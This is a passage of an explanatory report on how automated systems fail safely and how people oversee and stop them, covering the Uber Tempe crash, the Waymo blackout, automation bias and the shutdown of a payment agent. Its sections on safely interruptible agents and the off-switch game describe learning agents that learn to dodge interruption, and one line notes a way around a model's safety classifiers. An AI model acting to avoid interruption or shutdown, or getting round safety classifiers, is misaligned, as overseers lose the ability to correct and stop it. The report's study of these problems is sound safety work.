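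Automation can hide its own failures. A controller that compensates for a slow leak holds the readings steady until it no longer can, and the operator then has to take over in a crisis they didn't see develop. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

She recommends automatic shutdown wherever this is simple and cheap. A person can shut the process down if it can safely run for several more minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, and if no reliable one is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For failures that develop at speeds between these, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking. This practice requires either regular periods of manual control or a simulator, although no simulator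 can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

### How long drivers take

Researchers have tested takeovers most thoroughly in cars. They usually measure the time from an alarm to the driver's first action on the steering wheel or pedals. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Averages for particular experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers reacted faster when the situation was urgent, when the alarm used sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They reacted more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road.

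At 30 metres per second, a car covers about 81 metres in 2.7 seconds, and braking to a stop at 5 m/s² takes another 90 metres. Designers also have to allow for drivers who are slow to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that 26 people in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent.

These figures probably overstate how well people can take over. A driver may touch the wheel before understanding the situation, and volunteers in an experiment expect something to happen. Most importantly, most of them had an alarm to signal when to act. If the system doesn't detect its own failure, no alarm sounds and the driver has to notice the problem unaided.

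### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and an employee sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

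The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
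| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been and predicted her path from what the new kind of object would normally do. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. As a result, it never predicted that she would keep walking steadily across the road.

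Uber had also limited how hard the car could brake by itself. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second, the software suppressed braking for one second. During that second, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take control, but got no alert when the delay began. Uber introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

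The delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact. When it ended, the car still couldn't avoid her within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact and planned a gradual slowdown, but it hit her at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, steady braking at 7 m/s² throughout those 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, or to about 35 mph with the limit on how fast braking could build up. The software missed a better chance 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the car was 74 metres away and needed about 29 metres to stop at 7 m/s². That left enough room to stop even after a one-second delay. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

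The operator looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, about six seconds before the impact. She looked up about one second before it and began steering 0.02 seconds before it. She had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes or so. Over the whole drive, she looked towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

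The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named the operator's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. But it called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Uber's test fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune, the company had gone from two people in each car to one.

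About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had needed three seconds again, an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact would have come too late to help.

Uber had also switched off a safeguard that didn't depend on the operator. Its system deactivated the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic brakes whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

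The NTSB had already found a similar problem in a fatal 2016 crash, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing its path. As Dobbe recounts, the agency concluded that the car's design let the driver rely too heavily on the automation and disengage from driving for long periods. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that removing the driver only moves human error from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, when people write the code. Bainbridge had likewise named designers' mistakes as a major source of operating problems.

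### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

More time doesn't always solve the problem, because people tend to follow a computer's advice even when other information contradicts it. This tendency is called automation bias. In a 2012 systematic review of 74 studies, Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled the results they could from studies of clinical decision support. Wrong advice made an incorrect decision 26% more likely than no advice (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

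Experience only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong suggestions. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly, and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20% and 46%. The most experienced group had only a handful of members, so its figures are less certain, but even they often followed wrong suggestions.

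A hospital that counts on a doctor to catch a model's errors therefore can't use the doctor's unaided error rate in Chow's rule. If the doctor errs in 1% of cases alone but in 10% after seeing a wrong answer from the model, review is much less useful than the 1% rate suggests. One remedy is to have the doctor record a judgement before seeing the model's.

### Can an oversight rule do harm?

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, as these policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and that official takes the blame if something goes wrong. Dobbe reports a related warning that oversight can become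 a "rubber stamp" for harmful systems, with frontline staff blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

Some reviewers do catch errors. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a US child-welfare hotline whose risk-scoring tool had shown staff some wrong scores because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had their own information about each family, so they weren't relying on the score alone. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a broader case for such judgement. Engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, but few of their solutions would work without that variation.

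In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone (−0.23 standard deviations). The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. This suggests that review helps when the reviewer has knowledge the model lacks, and can make results worse when the reviewer is a weaker judge of the same evidence.

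Green would keep human review, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should be able to examine both before the system goes into use. The hotline study is the sort of evidence he asks for. It supports review by the staff it studied, using the information they had, and would not justify a rule that only requires a person somewhere in the process.

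### Learning from interruptions

Even a timely override can have a bad side effect if the system is still learning. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If people interrupt it while it is collecting reward, it may learn to avoid situations where they interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Fetching boxes therefore brings an average reward of 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

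"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it eventually acts as well as if no one would ever interrupt it again. It should not avoid or seek interruptions.

Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the relevant entry towards a target. If r is the reward just received and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards, the targets are:

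- Q-learning: r + γ × the value of the best action in the next state
- Sarsa: r + γ × the value of the action the agent actually takes in the next state

Suppose a robot gets no reward for entering a loading bay. In the bay, carrying a box is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0. A supervisor makes the robot stand still on half its visits, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The Q-learning target for entering the bay is always 0.9 × 10 = 9. The Sarsa target is 9 on some visits and 0 on others, or 4.5 on average. If staying out of the bay is worth 6, the Q-learning robot still goes in, but the Sarsa robot learns to stay out.

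Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of the best behaviour while the agent does something else. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including anything a supervisor forces on it. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change fixes this. When someone interrupts the agent, the modified Sarsa updates its table with an action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the forced one.

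*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested how on-policy and off-policy learners respond to interruption in a small simulated warehouse. The agent had to pass through a cell where it had a 50% chance of being held until the end of the episode. A2C, an on-policy learner, learned to take a longer route that prevented the interruption. Rainbow, an off-policy learner, did not learn to avoid being interrupted, as the theory predicts. This result required training Rainbow on the action the interruption forced on it rather than the one it had proposed.

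A learning method that ignores interruptions can do worse in other situations. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which 90% of its moves were random. Rainbow drank it because off-policy learning estimates future reward as if the agent will act perfectly from then on. With a Sarsa-style update, the agent learned to avoid the whisky.

The proofs for Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa also require that the agent can reach every state from every other and keeps trying every action. If people always interrupted it at the same place, it might never learn what lies beyond. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. In one of their schedules, this probability can be as high as 1/log t at step t, which is about 22% at step 100 and 7% at step one million. Multiplying it by a smaller constant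 lowers the probability but slows the learning. The designer of a dangerous machine would do better to make the button work every time and accept that the machine may not learn some parts of its task.

The theory assumes that the reward is correct and that only the interruptions distort what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong did not establish whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can be made safely interruptible as easily.

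### The off-switch game

A safely interruptible agent is indifferent to interruption. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a robot would have a positive reason to leave its off switch working. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to her, and it has three choices:

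1. Act without consulting her, which yields U.
2. Switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. Propose the action and wait. She either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting yields 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, which is 6 more than acting at once.

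Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability q. Waiting then yields 7 − 13q, which is better than acting at once if q is below about 46%. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good has much less reason to wait.

| Robot's estimate | Act at once | Wait, if she is never wrong | Wait, if she is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of 10, 30% chance of −20 | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
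| 99% chance of 10, 1% chance of −20 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

In the second row, waiting is better only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people rarely make mistakes when the stakes are high, but it involves the same trade-off. They don't think a robot should always defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone should not offer the child an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the child is a poor judge of whether it is doing it.

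The robot has a reason to wait for the human's decision because that decision depends on whether the action is good for her, and the robot might be wrong about that. If the switch went off at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two choices.

A designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants keeps asking about things it could have settled itself. The loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality. If the robot's estimate is confident but wrong, as a neural network's often is on unfamiliar inputs, the robot loses its incentive to let the person switch it off when the person most needs to.

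The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit the person, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It covers a single decision, in which the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have reason to delay her decision, consult those sources and judge for itself.

Waiting also has no downside in the game. In the example with the 10% error rate, the robot should wait only if the delay reduces the value of the outcome by less than 4.7. A loss that small is plausible for a robot proposing to rearrange a warehouse, but a car 1.2 seconds from a collision cannot wait for an answer.

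## How do safe failure, anomaly detection and human override overlap?

Safe failure is an outcome, anomaly detection is one possible trigger for a protective response, and human override is one form of that response. The three overlap when a monitor raises an alarm, a person acts on it, and the action keeps everyone safe. But each can occur without the other two, and a system with a good detector and an attentive operator can still fail dangerously.

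### Every combination is possible

| Alarm? | Does a person intervene? | A case that ends safely | A case that ends in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A fuse melts and breaks the circuit | A car misreads a sign and drives into a junction |
| No | Yes | An operator hears a bearing grinding and stops the machine | An operator cuts the power to a crane, and its electromagnet drops the load |
| Yes | No | A monitor hands a car to a backup controller, which brakes | An alarm sounds in an empty control room |
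| Yes | Yes | A ship's engineer answers an overheating alarm by stopping the engine in harbour | The engineer does the same in a narrow channel, and the ship runs aground |

A fuse can be called a detector only in a loose sense. It responds to excess current, but it doesn't compare the current with an expected pattern or send a signal that anyone has to act on.

The crane's magnet lets go when the power fails, as a bathyscaphe's magnets do, but here anyone standing underneath may die.

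One person or component can have several roles. The operator who hears the bearing both detects the problem and responds to it. When a hospital's model passes a doubtful scan to a doctor, the low confidence score is the trigger and the doctor's review is the response, but the patient is safe only if the doctor reads the scan correctly. An override can also be unrelated to any failure, as when a supervisor stops a warehouse robot because the order has changed.

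Measurements of one part, such as a monitor's AUROC or a driver's takeover time, are weak evidence of how well the others work. Finding out how often a system fails safely requires tracking its failures to their outcomes and counting those that hurt people.

### Following 100 failures through the safeguards

Suppose a machine has 100 failures, each of which would hurt someone if nothing intervened. A monitor detects 95 of them, the fallback handles 90% of those, and a person prevents harm in half of the rest.

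| Step | Made safe | Cause harm | Still to be dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects 95 of 100 | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| The fallback handles 90% of the 95 | 85.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| A person rescues half of the 9.5 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 0 |
| Total | 90.25 | 9.75 | 0 |

About 9.75 failures still cause harm, and slightly more than half of those are ones the monitor missed. If d is the share of failures detected, f the share of detected failures that the fallback handles, and p the share of the remainder that a person rescues, the share that causes harm is

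1 − d × [f + (1 − f) × p]

The formula shows what each improvement would achieve:

| Change to the example | Failures that cause harm |
|---|---|
| None | 9.75 |
| Remove the person | 14.5 |
| Raise detection from 95% to 99% | 5.95 |
| Make the fallback perfect | 5 |
| Make the person's rescues perfect | 5 |

A perfect fallback still leaves 5 harmful failures, because nothing activates it when the monitor raises no alarm. A perfect rescuer who acts only on alarms leaves the same 5. The number can fall further only if people notice failures themselves. If they notice 2 of the 5 in time and can activate the perfect fallback by hand, 3 failures cause harm. Designers should be careful about counting on this, because people are poor at watching for rare events.

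The 95% detection rate is also optimistic. In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, three monitors together caught about 48% of the detector's errors on ordinary pictures. If the detection rate were 48% and the other two figures stayed the same, about 54 of the 100 failures would cause harm.

The percentages for the fallback and the person each apply only to the failures that reach that step. In the example, the person deals with the 9.5 failures that the fallback couldn't handle, which are probably harder than average. If a company's operators rescued 80% of a random sample of failures, it could not put 80% into the formula. It would have to test them on cases that the fallback can't handle.

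The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which take up the time of the person who is supposed to perform the rescues.

### When one event defeats several safeguards

Designers often add a second safeguard in case the first one fails. If each of two monitors misses 5% of failures, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that both miss only 0.25%. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

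If two monitors each miss 5% of failures, multiplying the rates suggests that 0.25% of failures will get past both. That is correct only if the monitors are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss a failure when the first has missed it. If the second misses 60% of the failures that get past the first, 3% of failures get past both, which is 12 times as many.

A common-cause failure can occur even if the safeguards share no component. Suppose a car has a camera-based monitor, a laser sensor, and a remote operator who watches a video feed. Each misses 1% of hazards in ordinary weather and 50% in thick fog, and in either condition their misses are independent. If 2% of hazards occur in fog, each safeguard misses about 2% overall, and multiplying the three rates predicts that about 8 hazards in a million will get past all three. The true figure is about 2,500 in a million,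 over 300 times as many, and almost all of them occur in fog. Testing each safeguard separately in mixed weather would not reveal this.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) describe an extreme case in which ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and always fail in the same circumstances. All ten then fail together once in 10 times, so nine of them add nothing. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together only once in 10 billion times.

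Dung and Mai apply this reasoning to seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend, such as training on human feedback, and to seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. One condition is that developers are unwilling to accept the loss of performance that safety requires. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable differences. Their analysis is theoretical, and they did not measure how often any technique fails.

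They also argue that a technique can be worth adding because it fails in different circumstances, even if it fails more often. Suppose a company already has a monitor that misses 5% of failures and can add only one more. Monitor A also misses 5% of failures overall, but it was trained on the same data and misses 80% of the failures that the existing monitor misses. Monitor B misses 20% overall, but its misses are independent of the existing monitor's. Adding A leaves 4% of failures undetected, while adding B leaves 1%.

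To look for common causes of failure, a designer can list what each safeguard needs to work, such as a sensor, a training set, electricity, a network connection or a free member of staff. Anything that more than one safeguard needs is a possible common cause. Staff are easy to overlook because a person who handles one request well may not be able to handle 50 at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

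On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had about 1,000 cars in the city. Many of them stopped at junctions and blocked traffic.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. In some cases a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can proceed. The staff advise the car on the safest action but do not steer it, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains. The car waits until someone answers. The request therefore combines all three ideas: the car detects its own uncertainty, falls back to waiting, and leaves the decision to a person.

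This usually worked. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting so long that they added to the congestion.

The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) with the city's records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The start and peak of the outage come from Smart Cities Dive (2025), and the mayor's messages come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

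| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | The outage peaks at about 130,000 customers. Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
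| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo's hotline about a car blocking the way to a fire. Ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire truck |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 pm | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

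Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo says that more than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

These figures don't show how often the cars failed at dark signals. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so comparing them with the 7,000 crossings would be misleading. The 96% figure also doesn't distinguish a two-minute stop from a fifty-minute one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

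The city's figures are also incomplete. SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency believes many incidents went unrecorded because staff were busy with the emergency, and says it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

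One event had put several safeguards under pressure at once:

| Safeguard | Effect of the blackout |
|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Many went dark |
| Remote staff who confirm crossings | Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them |
| Waymo's hotline for the emergency services | Dispatchers made 31 calls lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold |
| Firefighters who can move a car by hand | The fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day |

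During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise crash appears earlier, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Each car did roughly what Waymo had designed it to do. Waiting ten seconds at a junction is a reasonable fallback for one car, but waiting may not be safe for a fleet, because many cars that wait for minutes on the same streets block ambulances, buses and one another.

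Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, doubts that stopping in a live lane is a safe state even for one vehicle. He wants the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. If a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he says, it arguably should not be classed as able to reach that condition without human help.

Before Waymo published its account, he also suggested that the cars might have lost their network connection or rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Other experts also suspected the network, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* states that the cars lost contact when mobile service failed. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention a loss of contact. The cause matters because extra remote staff would shorten a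 queue but wouldn't help a car that can't reach them.

### How a queue gets out of control

Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose a fleet's remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute, and a blackout raises the number of requests to 100 a minute (these numbers are hypothetical, not Waymo's). The backlog then grows by 60 requests a minute. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, the wait for a new request, in minutes, is the backlog divided by 40.

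| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.5 minutes |
| 5 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 | 600 | 15 minutes |

A real queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car doesn't send more requests. But by then most of the fleet would be standing still.

The delay also continues after the surge ends. If requests fall to 20 a minute after ten minutes, staff can reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute, so clearing it takes another half hour.

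Everyday experience gives little warning of this. In the standard model of a queue, requests arrive at random, averaging λ a minute, and take varying amounts of time to answer. If staff can answer an average of 40 a minute, the average wait is at most 1/(40 − λ) minutes, or 6 seconds at 30 requests a minute and 1 minute at 39. At 40 or more, the queue has no stable length. Waymo says that its confirmation procedure, which dates from its early deployment, had worked during smaller outages. One would expect this if requests had always stayed below capacity.

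A backlog also changes the calculation with 100 failures, in which a person rescued half of the cases the fallback could not handle. Suppose an answer is useful only if staff start on the request within two minutes. About 80 seconds into the hypothetical surge, the wait exceeds that limit. From then on, new requests get no useful help, and harmful failures rise from 9.75 to 14.5 per 100, the same as with no operator. Testing operators on one request at a time would not have revealed this increase.

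Chow's rule with a fixed penalty for review also fails when requests queue, because each request makes later ones wait longer. A threshold that suits a small fleet on a normal day can therefore produce far too many requests when a large fleet meets the same problem at once.

### Fixes and findings

Waymo told the CPUC in January 2026 that it had made two changes. The first is an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can respond sooner. This applies anomaly detection to the queue of requests instead of the road. In the hypothetical example, 60 cars would be waiting if the alert came after one minute, and 600 if it came after ten. The second change lets Waymo mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

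The second change removes some human checks when the streets are unusually chaotic. Whether that makes people safer depends on how often remote staff prevented mistakes compared with how often waiting cars caused harm. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that less human involvement would make the cars safer. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, draws the opposite lesson in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and ensure there is backup capacity for a catastrophe.

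Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for its worldwide fleet, according to CBS News. Cyprus Mail reports that the fleet had more than 2,500 cars around the time of the blackout, which would mean about one person for every 36 cars. That may be enough when requests are rare and unrelated. At the hearing in March, Waymo described a new system for handling urgent problems first, but SFCTA reports that the company would not say when it would increase its capacity. Such a system can help a great deal even without more staff. If 5 of the 100 requests a minute in the hypothetical surge came from cars blocking an emergency route, staff could answer those almost at once, while the others waited slightly longer.

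Complaints continued after the changes. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars again made heavy traffic worse on 4 July 2026, and the mayor raised the matter with the state.

After the blackout, both of California's regulators said they were looking into it, but neither seems to have published a formal finding on its cause. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did adopt new rules for all self-driving vehicles in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one city employee spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. When local officials close off an emergency zone, companies must also direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The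 rules on emergency response took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

The DMV later banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban, which was separate from the blackout, followed incidents in which the cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

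San Francisco had asked the CPUC to make disaster planning an early priority. The city wanted companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and test them in exercises with the city. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September, covers permits, exemptions, airports and vehicles built without driver controls, but has no section on power cuts or emergency plans.

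## How can an AI agent be stopped without causing further harm?

Ending an AI agent's process prevents it from starting anything new, but it doesn't finish or undo what the agent has already begun. A bank may be about to make payments the agent requested, a record may be half changed, the agent's passwords may still work, and other agents may still be following its instructions. The system is in a safe state only once people have dealt with these.

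### Stopping a payment agent

Suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers. For each invoice, the agent writes "in progress" in the company's ledger, sends an instruction to the bank, and changes the entry to "paid" when the bank confirms. One morning it misreads an email and replaces a supplier's account number with a stranger's. A monitor notices several payments to an unfamiliar account and raises an alarm. By then, the agent is partway through a batch of 200 invoices:

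| Invoices | Ledger entry | Position at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | Paid | Paid, but six payments went to the stranger |
| 4 | In progress | The company doesn't know |
| 10 | Scheduled | The bank will pay them tomorrow |
| 66 | Unpaid | No instruction yet |

Staff first end the agent's process immediately, even though this leaves four invoices unfinished, because the next payment might also go to the stranger. With a less serious error, they could let it finish the current invoices, which would leave less to sort out. They must also halt any agents that this one has started, such as one that emails suppliers to say their money is on its way. Someone should save the logs and the agent's working notes before restarting anything, because these may be the only record of what it was doing.

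Staff also revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and access tokens that let it use the bank and the ledger. A token can remain valid after the process ends, and any other program with a copy can use it. If the agent is still running, staff should revoke its bank access first, since an agent that has lost only the ledger could keep paying invoices without recording them. Revoking access doesn't cancel instructions the bank has already accepted, so someone has to cancel the ten scheduled payments separately. That person needs their own login, because if the company could reach the bank only through the agent's account, revoking it would lock out the people trying to recover the money.

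The four invoices marked "in progress" are ambiguous because the agent may have stopped just before or just after sending each payment instruction. Paying all four now could pay some suppliers twice, and marking them all as paid could leave some unpaid. Staff have to compare the ledger with the bank's records, a check accountants call reconciliation. If the bank received three of the four instructions, staff mark those invoices as paid and return the other to the queue. Giving every payment a unique reference number makes this much easier, and also lets the bank recognise and ignore a repeated instruction.

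Databases can undo some half-finished work automatically. They group changes into transactions and apply either every change in a transaction or none. If a process crashes after marking an invoice as paid but before reducing the cash balance, the database rolls back to the state before the transaction began. But the bank keeps its own records, which the company's database can't roll back. To undo the six wrong payments, the company has to take a compensating action, such as asking the bank to recall the money, which the stranger may already have spent.

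If staff restarted the agent now, it would use the same wrong account number. They have to correct the number and find out why the agent changed it. They might then let it process five invoices with a person approving each one, and restore its normal limits only if those go well. If they have cancelled all ten scheduled payments, 83 invoices still need paying, including the six whose money went to the wrong account. Even if the shutdown was right, a small supplier waiting for one of those payments is worse off because of it.

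### Limiting the damage in advance

An agent is easier to stop if it can't do much damage. In earlier advice reprinted by New Business, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends giving agents "only the minimum access they need, for the shortest time required". Security engineers call this least privilege. The payment agent doesn't need permission to change account numbers, and without that permission it could not have made the mistake.

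Short time limits on an agent's access can also reduce losses. Suppose the agent makes one payment a minute, worth £800 on average, and a thief copies its access token and pays at the same rate. The thief could make 480 payments, worth £384,000, with a token that lasts eight hours, but only 15, worth £12,000, with one that lasts 15 minutes. If the bank accepted only payments to approved suppliers, the thief would gain little from either token.

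A monitor that approves each payment beforehand should fail closed, so that payments wait if the monitor crashes. An hour's outage would delay 60 payments, which is usually a nuisance but could be serious if they were wages. A monitor that only reviews payments afterwards needs a different arrangement, such as agent access that lapses unless the monitor renews it every minute. In both cases, the control should run outside the agent, under credentials the agent doesn't have.

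For some tasks, the company's safest option may be not to use an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks because those solutions may carry less risk. A conventional program could pay the routine invoices and leave only the unusual ones to an agent.

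A developer can also hand a flagged request to a more restricted model instead of refusing it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), by the law professor Oren Perez, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Classifiers diverted requests touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. The user still got an answer, so a false alarm did less harm than a refusal would have. This works only if the classifiers recognise dangerous requests, and within three days the US government was pointing to a way around the safeguards.

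Switching models is harder in the middle of a task, because the second model inherits the first one's unfinished work. In the payment example, the company could let the second model read the ledger but not pay anyone. That model could then list the unfinished invoices for a person to check.

### The Hugging Face incident

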